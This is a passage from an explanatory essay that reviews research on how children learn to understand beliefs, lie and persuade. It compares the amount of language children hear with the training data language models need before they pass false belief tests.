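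This evidence is weaker support for learning about minds by reading. The younger signers learned their language by talking with people who answered them, and no child in these studies learned about minds from one-way language. Failing a false belief task also doesn't show that someone can't influence others. A person could learn by trial and error what pleases an employer without representing the employer's beliefs.

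### Fewer playmates

The COVID-19 closures did roughly the reverse, leaving children with language but taking away much of their company. In *The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood*, Scott, Nguyentran and Sullivan (2024) tested 41 Californian children aged three to five before the state closed down, and another 55 after restrictions on research with families had ended. The two groups were similar in age, family income and parents' education.

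Among children from the poorer and less educated half of the families, the odds of answering the standard false belief questions correctly were about 2.7 times as high before the closures as after, and about seven times as high on an easier version of the task. Children from the better-off half showed no significant difference. The children tested after the closures did as well as those tested before on language and self-control, and they remembered the stories at least as well, so the deficit seems to be specific to understanding beliefs.

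Scott and colleagues suspect that the children had lost playmates and that parents under strain talked less about thoughts and feelings, but they don't know how any of these children spent the lockdown. The poorer half contained fewer than 50 children across both groups, so chance differences between the two sets of families could explain part of the result. The result is only weak evidence that ordinary language skills don't guarantee an understanding of minds.

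Research on siblings supports the same conclusion, though the results are mixed. Early studies found that children with more siblings did better on false belief tasks. Later studies found a benefit only from older siblings, or only from siblings between one and twelve years old, and several found no benefit. Hou, Gong and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Reciprocal and Dynamic Development Model for the Effects of Siblings* that the effect depends on what siblings do together. In one study they review, children who cooperated more with an older sibling at 33 months did better on false belief tasks seven months later. In another, three- to five-year-olds who argued by referring to a sibling's feelings or intentions did better than those who only stated their own wishes or hit out.

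If Hou and colleagues are right, a quiet child in a large household may get little interactive data. But children who understand minds well are probably easier to cooperate with and better at arguing, so their understanding could be partly a cause of these interactions.

### Which experiences change the outcome

*Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* (El Mouslih, Hodgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a pooled analysis of 104 studies covering nearly 9,000 children. Language ability accounted for 18% of the differences in false belief scores, and for 10% after adjusting for age. The link was strongest for children's memory of sentences like "she thinks that the sky is red", which can be true even when the statement inside them is false.

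El Mouslih and colleagues also discuss a study in which mothers' use of mental-state words predicted their children's later understanding of minds, but the children's early understanding didn't predict the mothers' later talk. They take this as a sign that the talk helps cause the understanding. The pattern makes it unlikely that mothers were just responding to perceptive children, but mothers who talk a lot about minds might also pass on genes that help, or do something else that matters more.

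The Swedish results look weaker on a closer reading. Children whose parents used a larger share of words about thinking and knowing when the children were three had better theory of mind at four. But a larger share of these words at age two was associated with worse theory of mind at four, as was a larger share of words about desires at age three. Sehlstedt and colleagues tested 36 possible links between parents' talk and children's level or rate of progress. Five were statistically significant, two of them negative, and chance alone would produce about two significant links. Only 32 of the 80 children took the test at age five, because the pandemic stopped the study.

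With samples this small, the simplest explanation for the negative result at age two is noise. The result might instead mean that children that young are not ready to benefit from talk about thoughts. However, *The Construction of Self in Relationships*, a study of mothers and children reading picture books, cites research in which mothers' talk about thoughts and knowledge at 24 months predicted how much children talked about mental states at 33 months.

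Parents' talk may also matter more for children in families of lower social status. *Differential Effects of the Home Language and Literacy Environment on Child Language* reports a link between parents' mental-state talk and children's theory of mind only in these families, which is also where Scott and colleagues found their pandemic effect. We would expect this pattern if children gain most from the first social data they get and little from more. Children from better-off families might also score closer to the top of the scale, which would make a link harder to detect.

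Training experiments are better evidence of cause. In *The Role of Language in the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2003), Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some groups handled deceptive objects, which look like one thing but are another. Children who handled these objects without any talk about them didn't improve at false belief tasks. Children did improve if they talked with an adult about what the object had seemed to be and what it really was. A group that had no deceptive objects but heard sentences with one statement inside another also improved. The children who got both kinds of language improved most.

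This agrees with the findings from deaf children that experience without language teaches less. Stefan Hofmann and colleagues found similar success when they pooled 45 controlled experiments in *Training Children's Theory-of-Mind* (2016). Trained children scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher than untrained children, which means the average trained child did better than about 77% of untrained ones. Some of that gain may come from practice at the test, since training often uses very similar stories.

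Three short sessions add very little to the roughly 15 million words that a three-and-a-half-year-old has already heard, yet they make a measurable difference. This suggests that the kind of data matters much more than the amount, at least for a child who is already close to understanding minds. The sessions can't show how little data a learner starting from nothing would need.

### What evolution may have supplied

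The most serious objection to counting the words children hear is that children don't start from nothing. Frank offers three possible explanations for why children need so much less language than models: they learn through all their senses, they learn in conversation, and evolution shaped their brains long before they heard a word. Some psychologists think infants are born with knowledge of objects and of agents, meaning things that act to achieve goals. Others think infants inherit a way of learning that produces such knowledge very quickly. In either case, some of the learning took place during their ancestors' evolution, so recordings of a child's experience can't capture it.

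The best-known evidence that this inheritance includes an understanding of other people's beliefs is a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon. Infants of 15 months watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy than when she reached for the one where she had left it, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief.

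*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), a study of words such as "might" and "must", cites this experiment along with evidence that two-year-olds use "maybe" correctly. Both suggest that children have some of the concepts well before they can pass the standard test. The study also notes that children are slow to use "might" and "must" to say how likely something is partly because adults rarely use the words that way when talking to them.

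Later experiments with infants have had much less clear results. In a related task, researchers track where a toddler looks just before a person reaches for something, to see whether the toddler expects the person to go to the wrong place. According to *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing*, many studies have failed to reproduce the original success with two-year-olds. One group closely repeated the task several times and sometimes found the effect in one version of the story, but never in the other.

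*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* (2025) measured infants' pupil size and found no sign that 18-month-olds predicted what a person would do, whether her belief was true or false. This is weak evidence that they don't understand false beliefs, because a test that fails to detect the easier prediction, from a true belief, is unlikely to detect the harder one. By contrast, *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (2022) found that another person's belief about whether an object was present affected how 14-month-olds searched for it. The study tested 64 infants and left out 35 more, mostly because they fussed or wouldn't search.

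ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once, in the hope that larger samples will settle disputes like this one. Its ten-year review, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), concludes that "some, but not all findings" replicate well, and that current methods have limitations that larger samples can't fix. So the claim that infants understand false beliefs is neither established nor refuted.

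The evidence about two-and-a-half-year-olds is firmer, but it may not show that they understand beliefs. Several studies found that they pass an easier version of the task that Scott and colleagues also used. A girl puts an apple in one of two places and leaves, and her brother takes it away altogether, so the child doesn't have to ignore an apple that is still there. The child also practises answering "where" questions. Of the children tested before the pandemic, whose average age was nearly five, 79% passed, about the same as the two-and-a-half-year-olds in the earlier studies. If the task measured a growing understanding of beliefs, the older children should have done better. With no apple in sight, a child could pass just by pointing to the place they associate with the girl and her apple.

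How many words children need therefore depends on which test one accepts. The middle column uses the average from the Denver recordings.

| Evidence of understanding false beliefs | Age | Frank's lower rate | Recorded average | Frank's upper rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' looking times (disputed) | 15 months | 1.5 million | 5.6 million | 15 million |
| Easier task | 30 months | 3 million | 11 million | 30 million |
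| Standard task | 48 months | 4.8 million | 18 million | 48 million |

Using the earliest test instead of the latest divides the count by about three, less than the tenfold difference between Frank's two rates. The choice of test matters more for identifying what kind of data children learn from. At 15 months, infants understand few words and hardly any about thinking, so if they do expect people to act on false beliefs, they can't have learned it from what anyone told them.

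How much an inherited bias would reduce the data a child needs depends on what exactly the child inherits. Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules: people look for things where they are, and people look for things where they last saw them. People usually know where their things are, so the two rules nearly always predict the same behaviour, and the learner can distinguish them only when somebody is mistaken. Say each mistake the learner sees is four times as likely under the second rule as under the first. A learner who starts out thinking the rules equally likely will be more than 95% sure of the second after three mistakes, when the odds are 4³, or 64, to 1, while one who starts out giving it a one-in-a-million chance will need 13.

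Even a huge head start of this kind avoids only ten mistakes. If one episode in a thousand contains a mistake, ten mistakes correspond to 10,000 episodes, or about a month for a child who sees a few hundred a day.

The saving could be far larger if children inherit the idea itself. Both learners in the example already know that people exist, and that people see some events and miss others. A learner who didn't know this would have to work it out from sights and sounds, or from text, and nobody knows how much data that would take.

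*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) models a three-year-old's theory of mind as a small programming language that can express what someone knows or wants, but not what someone thinks. "Thinks" is harder to add because it requires putting one description of the world, possibly a false one, inside another. On this account, a child learns to pass the false belief task by adding one construction to a system that already works. The model matches what three-year-olds get right and wrong, but it was built to do so. It also doesn't show whether the simpler language comes from evolution or from the first three years of life.

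What children inherit through evolution isn't enough by itself for them to understand minds. The first generation of Nicaraguan signers had the same inheritance as everyone else and more than twenty years of company, but they still had trouble with false beliefs until their language developed. Children also seem to need a modest amount of the right experience, much of it in language. The 18 million words are a fair estimate of how much language they typically get before they understand minds. The figure is a poor guide for a learner without a human brain, because nobody knows how many words the inheritance replaces.

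## How children learn to lie and persuade

Most children start deceiving people long before they pass the false belief task at about age four. In *The early deception survey (EDS)*, Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026) asked parents about 16 kinds of deception and estimated that a quarter of children have used at least one kind by 10 months, half by 16 months and nearly all by 38 months.

Children's first deceptions are simple. According to the University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception*, two-year-olds pretend not to hear that it is time to tidy up, or shake their heads when asked if they ate the chocolate. Three-year-olds can make up claims such as "a ghost ate the chocolate". They may also say truthfully that a sibling hit them but leave out that they hit first, which is a palter like Mira's remark about the top cupboard.

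Parents may be reading too much into some of this behaviour. A toddler who eats sweets under the table may have learned only that nobody tells him off there. Children's survey scores were also unrelated to their performance on laboratory deception tasks, and parents and nursery staff agreed poorly about the same child.

### Lies that fall apart

In the standard laboratory test of lying, a researcher puts a toy behind the child, asks the child not to peek, and leaves the room while a hidden camera records. The researcher then returns and asks whether the child peeked.

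Angela Evans and Kang Lee ran this test with 65 two- and three-year-olds in a 2013 study. About 80% peeked. Roughly a quarter of the two-year-olds who peeked denied it, as did half of the three-year-olds. Children were more likely to lie if they did well at a game in which they had to hold back the obvious response. According to the British Psychological Society, Evans and Lee concluded that the youngest children were honest because they lacked the self-control to lie, not because they were morally pure.

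When the researcher then asked what the toy might be, 76% of the liars named it, which exposed the lie. Children get better at hiding their lies as they grow older, but only gradually. The Conversation's *Pants on fire* describes another experiment in which about 80% of lying three- and four-year-olds gave themselves away, compared with 70% of five-year-olds and half of six- and seven-year-olds.

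Some failed lies show a child who has seen the problem but can't solve it. *Children as Liars and Targets of Lies* (Knapp, McGlone and colleagues) describes a five-year-old who said she hadn't peeked at the toy but had touched it, and it "felt purple", so it was probably Barney (a purple dinosaur from television). It also retells the story of a boy who phoned his school, pretending to be his father, to say that his son was ill, but answered "My father" when the teacher asked who was speaking.

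Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee's 2008 study of children aged three to eight suggests why some children can tell a lie but not keep it up. Children who understood false beliefs were more likely to deny peeking. Those with the more advanced skill of understanding beliefs about beliefs were better at keeping up the lie. One test of this skill is a story in which Xiaoming moves a birthday present to trick his mother, without noticing that she is watching through the window. The child is asked where Xiaoming thinks she will look. The correct answer is the original hiding place, because Xiaoming doesn't know that she saw him move the present.

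Similarly, a child who has denied peeking has to answer as a child who hadn't peeked would, because the researcher will consider what such a child would know. This takes more than knowing that the researcher was out of the room.

Children also have to learn when not to lie. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a game in which one player points to one of two boxes and the other guesses which box holds a sweet. Someone who always points to the wrong box is as predictable as someone who always points to the right one. Children over seven mostly deceived their opponent but sometimes told the truth, as adults do.

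### Whether understanding minds makes children lie

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, tested whether understanding beliefs helps children lie or whether the two skills simply improve independently with age. They selected three-year-olds who didn't lie and taught half of them about beliefs.

The children first played a game in which they hid a sweet under one of two cups while the researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and always looked where the child pointed, so children could keep the sweet only by pointing to the empty cup. The study continued with 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

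Each child was randomly assigned to training about either minds or quantities, with six sessions held every other day. In one exercise about minds, the child opened a pencil box, found something other than pencils, and had to say what another person would expect to find inside. Afterwards, the children trained on minds lied more in the hiding game than the others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that the difference remained 30 days later.

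Nobody taught these children to lie, and a pencil box has little in common with a hiding game. The simplest explanation is that they learned something general about beliefs and used it to get what they wanted. This is good evidence that conversation about minds can teach a child to deceive without practice, at least when the lie is simple and the victim believes everything.

But children can also learn to deceive through practice. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children just under three played a similar game ten times a day for ten days. Most started with little or no ability to deceive and learned how without any training. *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too*, in Quartz, reports that some learned almost immediately and another group lied every time by the eighth day, after at most 80 rounds. A slow group was still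 lying only 41% of the time at the end. The fastest children had started with better theory of mind and self-control.

A three-year-old may need anything from a handful of attempts to more than a hundred, depending on what the child already understands. It is less clear what the children who needed dozens of rounds had learned. With two cups and an opponent who always falls for the trick, a child can learn from the rewards to point to the empty cup without thinking about what the opponent believes, but this rule would fail against someone who caught on, as an older sibling might.

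Practicing deception may also teach children about beliefs. In another experiment by Ding and colleagues, four days of training in deception improved children's scores on theory of mind tasks. The researchers tested the children only a day later, so the gain may not have lasted.

### How strong the link is

Outside training experiments, the link between theory of mind and lying is weak. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found average correlations of 0.17 and 0.23. Theory of mind therefore accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in how much children lie (the squares of those correlations).

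Wang and colleagues tested 104 Chinese children, aged four and a half on average, three times at four-month intervals. Children who understood false beliefs better lied more in the hiding game at the next test, after allowing for age, language, self-control, family background and earlier lying. A one-standard-deviation increase in false belief scores predicted about a quarter of a standard deviation more lying, which is less than one extra lie in ten rounds.

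Earlier lying did not predict later understanding of beliefs, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding leads to lying but not the reverse. The data from between the second and third tests are weak evidence on this point. Even children's earlier false belief scores did not predict their later ones over that period, so the study had little chance of detecting a smaller effect of practice at lying.

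Other results differ. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children*, followed three- and four-year-olds and found no link between understanding false beliefs and later lying. Children who understood that people can want different things did lie more later, and most children grasp this before they understand false beliefs. Perhaps children need no more insight than this to start lying.

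The training experiment and the weak correlations are compatible. Ding and colleagues chose children who didn't lie at all, so a little understanding could make a large difference. Most of the children in Wang's study could already pass simple false belief tasks, and whether they lied probably depended more on whether they wanted to, since a child who can lie well may not care much about a sticker. This also fits the finding, which Wang and colleagues cite, that theory of mind is linked much more strongly to keeping up a lie than to telling one.

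### Fitting an argument to the listener

A child can lie about a sweet knowing only that the other person didn't see where it went. Winning an argument is easier when the child knows what the other person believes and which of those beliefs keeps them from agreeing.

In 2000, Karen Bartsch and Kamala London studied how children persuade, using stories in which a child wants something from a parent, such as a pet. They told children what the parent believed and asked them to think of an argument or choose one. Children didn't reliably use the parent's belief until well after the age when most pass the false belief task.

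In 2007, Bartsch, London and a colleague found that children succeeded at a younger age when the task was easier. Children aged three to seven chose what to say to a puppet that refused to stroke a puppy because it thought puppies bite. Saying that this puppy was gentle was a better answer than praising its soft fur, because it addressed the puppet's fear. Older children chose better, and among children of the same age, those who did well on false belief tasks chose better than the others.

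The same pattern appears in Poland. In *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument*, Kołodziejczyk gave 253 children aged four to eight picture stories about persuading a parent. Older children and those who better understood false beliefs made more use of the parent's beliefs in their arguments.

Parents usually have more than one belief about a pet. A mother might think a bird would be clean but noisy, so to persuade her, her son should offer to get a quiet one. Four- and five-year-olds find it harder to choose the right reply when they hear about both beliefs than when they hear only about the noise. With both, they also have to work out which one her son needs to address.

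In a 2013 study by Virginia Slaughter, Candida Peterson and Chris Moore, children aged three to eight tried to persuade a reluctant puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. Those with better theory of mind produced more arguments. Differences in age and language ability didn't fully explain this link, just as they don't fully explain the link between theory of mind and lying.

The link between theory of mind and persuasion may still be partly a product of how researchers measure persuasion. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* points out that they mostly score the variety and quality of a child's arguments, and treat both as signs that the child has considered the listener's point of view. Such a measure is bound to correlate somewhat with theory of mind. It also leaves out whether the child persuaded anyone, so a child who just keeps saying "please" would get a low score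 even though this might well work.

Adult-level persuasion comes much later than the first lie. Researchers have seen few children younger than 11 or 12 challenge an opponent's evidence, for example by asking where it came from. At the average rate in the Denver recordings, a twelve-year-old has heard about 54 million words, three times as many as a four-year-old, and has probably read a good deal as well.

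### How much practice children get

In 2003, Anne Wilson, Melissa Smith and Hildy Ross published a study of the lies young children tell at home. Children lied to escape blame, to get a sibling into trouble and to control what other people did. Their parents rarely said anything about the lying itself, though they often disputed the facts or dealt with what the child had done. A child who lies at home therefore gets some feedback, but not consistently.

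Christianity Today's *Why Kids Lie* (2008) quotes observations of children in their everyday surroundings, in which four-year-olds lied once every two hours and six-year-olds about once every hour and a half. Over a 12-hour day, that is six lies at age four and about eight at age six. If a child tells three lies a day between the second and fourth birthdays and an average of seven a day between the fourth and sixth, the total is about 7,000 lies.

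The survey by Hoicka and colleagues gives a much lower figure. Among children whose parents said their child had ever deceived anyone, half had done so in the last day. If deceptions happen at random, this means about 0.7 a day, or 1,000 over the four years. The figure is probably too low for five-year-olds, because the survey covered only children under four and parents don't notice every deception.

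Lies are a small part of a child's practice at persuasion. Observers have counted roughly three to six quarrels an hour between young siblings at home, and a child might spend three hours a day with siblings or playmates. Children also ask adults for things all day. In the Denver recordings, two-year-olds had about 500 exchanges a day with adults. The estimate below uses the guess that between 5% and 20% of these were attempts to get the adult to do something, and that the daily number stays the same until age six.

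| Attempts between the second and sixth birthdays | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and other deceptions | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Quarrels with siblings and playmates | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| Requests and pleas to adults | 37,000 | 146,000 |
| Total | 51,000 | 179,000 |

By age six, a child has made perhaps 50,000 to 180,000 attempts to influence someone. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, since the largest row depends on a guess and lies told during quarrels may be counted twice. The lower end is close to the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their model of how listeners react. But many of a child's attempts are a single word, such as "juice", while each of those conversations was a sustained effort to change someone's opinion.

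Given this estimate, a lack of practice is unlikely to explain why children improve slowly at lying. They can discover a simple lie in fewer than a hundred rounds of a game, yet after thousands of lies at home, about half of six- and seven-year-olds still give themselves away when asked a follow-up question. They may first need more mature self-control or a better grasp of what other people think they know.

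Children also practice mostly on a few people. If a child tells 7,000 lies to ten parents, siblings, carers and friends, each of them hears about 700. That is plenty for the child to learn that Grandma gives in at the second request, but it teaches very little about how strangers differ. A model trained on conversations with thousands of strangers has nearly the opposite mix of data, covering a great variety of people but only a little of each.

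Some of what children learn carries over to strangers. Knapp and colleagues report that when children lie, their faces and gestures are natural enough by age six to convince many adults, including police officers and judges. Follow-up questions are harder for them than keeping a straight face, though, and the same children may give themselves away when asked what the toy was.

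## How much text language models need before they track beliefs

Language models get most of their social data from text, so a comparison with children can start by counting words. Pythia and OLMo 2 are the most useful models for this because their developers published how much text they trained on and released copies saved at many points during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) report in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that the larger Pythia models were trained on 299 billion tokens, and that OLMo 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained on 5 trillion in the main stage of pretraining.

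At the average rate in the Denver recordings, a child has heard about 22 million words by the fifth birthday. At three quarters of a word per token, the comparison is:

Pythia: 299 billion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 224 billion words, or 10,000 times the child's total

OLMo 2 13B: 5 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 3.75 trillion words, or 170,000 times the child's total

With Frank's lower and upper rates for children, the first multiple would range from about 4,000 to 37,000, and the second from about 60,000 to 600,000.

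Much of a model's training text has nothing to do with people, but that can't explain the gap. If only one word in a thousand came from a passage about what somebody thought, felt or wanted, OLMo 2 13B would still have been trained on 3.75 billion words of such passages, 170 times as many words as the child has heard in total.

These ratios show how much text the developers used, which may be far more than a model needs to track beliefs. To find out how much it needs, researchers have to test the same model repeatedly as it trains.

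### Giving a false belief test to a model

Since a model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions, researchers give it a story that stops just before the answer. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends with David coming home and the words "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers then compare the probabilities that the model gives the two locations as the next word:

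log-odds = log₂ (P(garage) / P(fridge))

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 30% and "fridge" 10%, the ratio is 3 and the log-odds are about 1.6. A positive number means the model gives "garage" the higher probability, which is correct because David doesn't know the wine has moved.

A model that always chose the original location would get every story like this right, so each story has a second version in which David watches Marta move the wine and the correct answer is the fridge. A model that ignores what David saw will give the same answer to both versions and score 50%.

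Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 12 stories of this kind, which they wrote themselves so the model couldn't have memorised them. Each story has 16 versions. Half end with "David thinks the wine is in the" and half with "David goes to get the wine from the". Every version mentions both locations twice, in varying order, so always choosing the first or the latest one doesn't help.

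GPT-3, which was trained on more than 200 billion words, favoured the correct location 74.5% of the time. People, who read one story each, were right 82.7% of the time. Trott and colleagues calculated that human score after excluding nearly half of the 1,156 participants, who had failed simple questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

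The filter seems reasonable, because three quarters of the wrong answers to the simple questions named neither location, which suggests that people weren't reading. But the 82.7% score is for attentive readers only, so a model that scores slightly lower may do about as well as a distracted reader.

### Size and text together

Four years later, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same stories to 41 open models. Only 14 reliably changed their predictions according to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 13B, which reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. A few larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did no better.

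Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text had no statistically significant effect, which is odd because a model trained on no text would fail.

Rivière and colleagues found that more training text helps language models track beliefs, but only if the models are large enough. They tested copies of Pythia and OLMo 2 from different points in training. The Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance throughout. OLMo 2 1B learned little from its 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in the main stage of pretraining.

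The two studies disagree because the study of 41 models compared only finished models, while Rivière and colleagues could follow a single model from almost no text to trillions of tokens. Finished models from one family tend to have trained on similar amounts of text. The three OLMo 2 models that Rivière and colleagues tested, for example, trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens, while the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the study of 41 models, the amount of text therefore varied mostly between developers, who also make many other choices differently. That study also estimated one overall effect for each factor, so it would have missed an effect of text that appears only in large models. Rivière and colleagues tested whether a model's size changed how much it gained from more text.

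Pythia also trained on a different mixture of text from OLMo 2, so its failure may not be entirely due to too little text. Averaged over training, Pythia 12B was right about 64% of the time when the character had seen the move and 34% of the time when the character hadn't. It tended to name the object's real location, as most three-year-olds do.

At around 12 billion parameters, 224 billion words were too few for Pythia to track beliefs, but 3.75 trillion were enough for OLMo 2. Larger models may need less text. GPT-3, which had about 13 times as many parameters as OLMo 2 13B, matched it with roughly a twentieth of the text.

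If so, brain size could explain part of the gap between children and models. Trott and colleagues noted in 2022 that the adult human neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 850 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. They also warned that the two are hard to compare. A synapse isn't a parameter, and nobody knows how far the trend would continue. The 170,000-fold ratio also comes from only one medium-sized model, so it doesn't show how much text models in general need to learn about minds.

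### The trouble with "thinks"

A model can score 75% overall and still make errors in a strange pattern. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) had 17 open models complete the same 192 stories. When the last sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere, rather than that he goes to get it, the models did better if he had missed the wine being moved from the garage and worse if he had seen it. The word "thinks" made them more likely to choose the garage in both cases.

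Larger models did much better on stories about false beliefs but worse on stories about true ones, so a study that left out the true-belief stories would exaggerate how much models gain from size. Models were better at true beliefs on average in Rivière and colleagues' study because the average included small models and early stages of training, when a model mostly names the object's real location. Late in training, OLMo 2 13B's accuracy dropped suddenly on true-belief stories with "thinks", just as it rose on false-belief stories without the word.

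The models probably learned this from ordinary usage. People who are sure that Bo went to the store usually say that Alex *knows* Bo went, so saying that Alex *thinks* Bo went suggests that Alex may be wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the bias appears during pretraining and isolated a pattern of activity inside the models, tied to the word "think", that drives it.

People have the same bias. In the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues, the word "thinks" influenced people about as much as it influenced the average model, but what the character had seen influenced people far more than it influenced any model. Models seem able to learn from text what a word hints at about as well as people do, but they seem to have more trouble working out who saw what.

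The errors in another test are harder to excuse. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence to be about Marta, who moved the wine herself and must know where it is. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B still wrongly favoured the garage. It leaned further towards the garage if David had missed the move, as if it were attributing his ignorance to Marta.

The same model learned to report where the object was at the beginning and end of a story, and who had moved it, before it began to pass the false belief test. But it could not reliably identify who had put the object in its first location, and tended to name the person who moved it later. It seems unlikely that a model with a coherent picture of the scene would get David's belief right and still make these mistakes. Someone trying to deceive David with Marta's help would need to keep track of which of them did what.

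### What post-training adds

Some of the ability appears only after post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining. OLMo 2 13B finished pretraining only slightly above chance on the hardest stories, in which David has missed the move and the word "thinks" doesn't give a hint. It improved markedly after training on example responses and human preferences. Similarly, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy in 2022 was 60.4% before it was trained to follow instructions and 73.4% afterwards.

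van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models with 73 children aged 7 to 10 at two schools in the Netherlands. The tests included beliefs about beliefs, white lies and sarcasm. OpenAI's instruction-trained models often did better than the children, while models with only pretraining failed most of the tests. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction training rewards a model for cooperating with the person it is talking to, which requires taking that person's point of view into account.

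The evidence is mixed on whether instruction training improves belief tracking, which would support the view that social skill needs feedback from people. In the 2026 study of 41 models, instruction training had no significant effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it improved performance and reduced the bias caused by the word "thinks", but that further training in reasoning made the bias worse.

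It is also unclear whether post-training teaches a model about beliefs or just makes it use what it has already learned. The second explanation is more plausible, because the models had already been trained on many stories about mistaken people, and raters' preferences for helpful answers provide very little information about who knows what.

### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

Giving a model only as much language as a child gets allows a more direct comparison between the two. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on about 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children, slightly more than a five-year-old has heard. The models chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 78% of the time.

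These transcripts were worse training data than other text, even though parents might speak to children in a way that makes language unusually easy to learn. Models trained on the same amount of mixed text, including children's books and simple Wikipedia articles, scored 82% on grammar and were much better at judging which words have similar meanings. Presenting the conversations in order of the children's ages made little difference. Feng and colleagues concluded that children's advantage comes from how they learn rather than from the words they hear. They didn't test whether the models track beliefs, but listed theory of mind among the tests to add.

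In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained language models on transcripts of recordings from cameras that children in 20 English-speaking families wore at home. The models learned more grammar as the amount of text increased, but stayed at chance, about 50%, on a test of everyday knowledge that includes social situations. Models trained on dialogues written by GPT-4 improved on every test as the amount of text increased, up to 200 million words.

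The transcripts from all 20 families came to only about 2.8 million tokens, less than a child hears in a year. The failure on everyday knowledge is therefore weak evidence about what a model could learn from a five-year-old's full experience. This study didn't include a false belief test either.

One recent study did test models of this kind on beliefs. Dhole (2026), in *BabyReasoningBench*, used two models from the BabyLM challenge, a competition in which researchers train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller amount is about what a child at the average Denver rate has heard by the age of two and a quarter. The larger is close to the most that a ten-year-old is likely to have heard. Each model answered 11 multiple-choice questions of each type, and these are the numbers it got right:

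| Type of false belief question | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne | 7 | 7 |
| Object moved while someone is away | 4 | 7 |
| Mixed stories | 7 | 9 |
| Infant looking-time experiment, put into words | 9 | 10 |

The larger model answered 33 of the 44 questions correctly, which looks impressive compared with Pythia, but the score may overstate how well it tracks beliefs. The questions of each type are variations on a single original, so a model that happens to prefer one kind of answer could get several right by luck. None of the benchmark's 19 tasks tests true beliefs, so a model that always preferred the object's original location would do well here but get only 50% on the stories about David and Marta. Dhole describes the models' grasp of beliefs as fragile, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

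The models in all these experiments are also small, with about a hundredth as many parameters as OLMo 2 13B. OLMo 2 1B gained little even from trillions of tokens, so a small model may fail after training on a child's words when those words would be enough for a bigger learner. A fair test would need a much larger model that could learn from 20 million words without just memorising them, and current training methods are poor at that.

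### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

What a model learns may matter more than how many words it needs to learn it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of two open models to see how they pass the task. They did most of the work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters.

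The experiment compared the model's answers to three kinds of problem. In the first kind, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the second kind, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is which street the picture shows. In 1990, the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik found that preschoolers had trouble with photograph problems like this too.

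The third kind is a few lines of Python code. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. The command `b = a` only gives the list a second name, so any change to `a` also shows up in `b`. The copied list becomes out of date in the same way as Alice's belief and the photograph, although the program involves no people.

Language models contain many small components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Sahin and colleagues ran the model on two versions of a problem, such as one where Alice missed the move and one where she saw it. They then copied a single head's output from one version into the other. If the model's answer shifted, that head was helping to determine it. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads.

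Two groups of attention heads did most of the computation. One group, in the middle of the network, marked whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A later group used that signal to look up either the old value or the current one. Adding the effects of changing the signal and the correct answer separately predicted the effect of changing both, with a correlation of 0.98.

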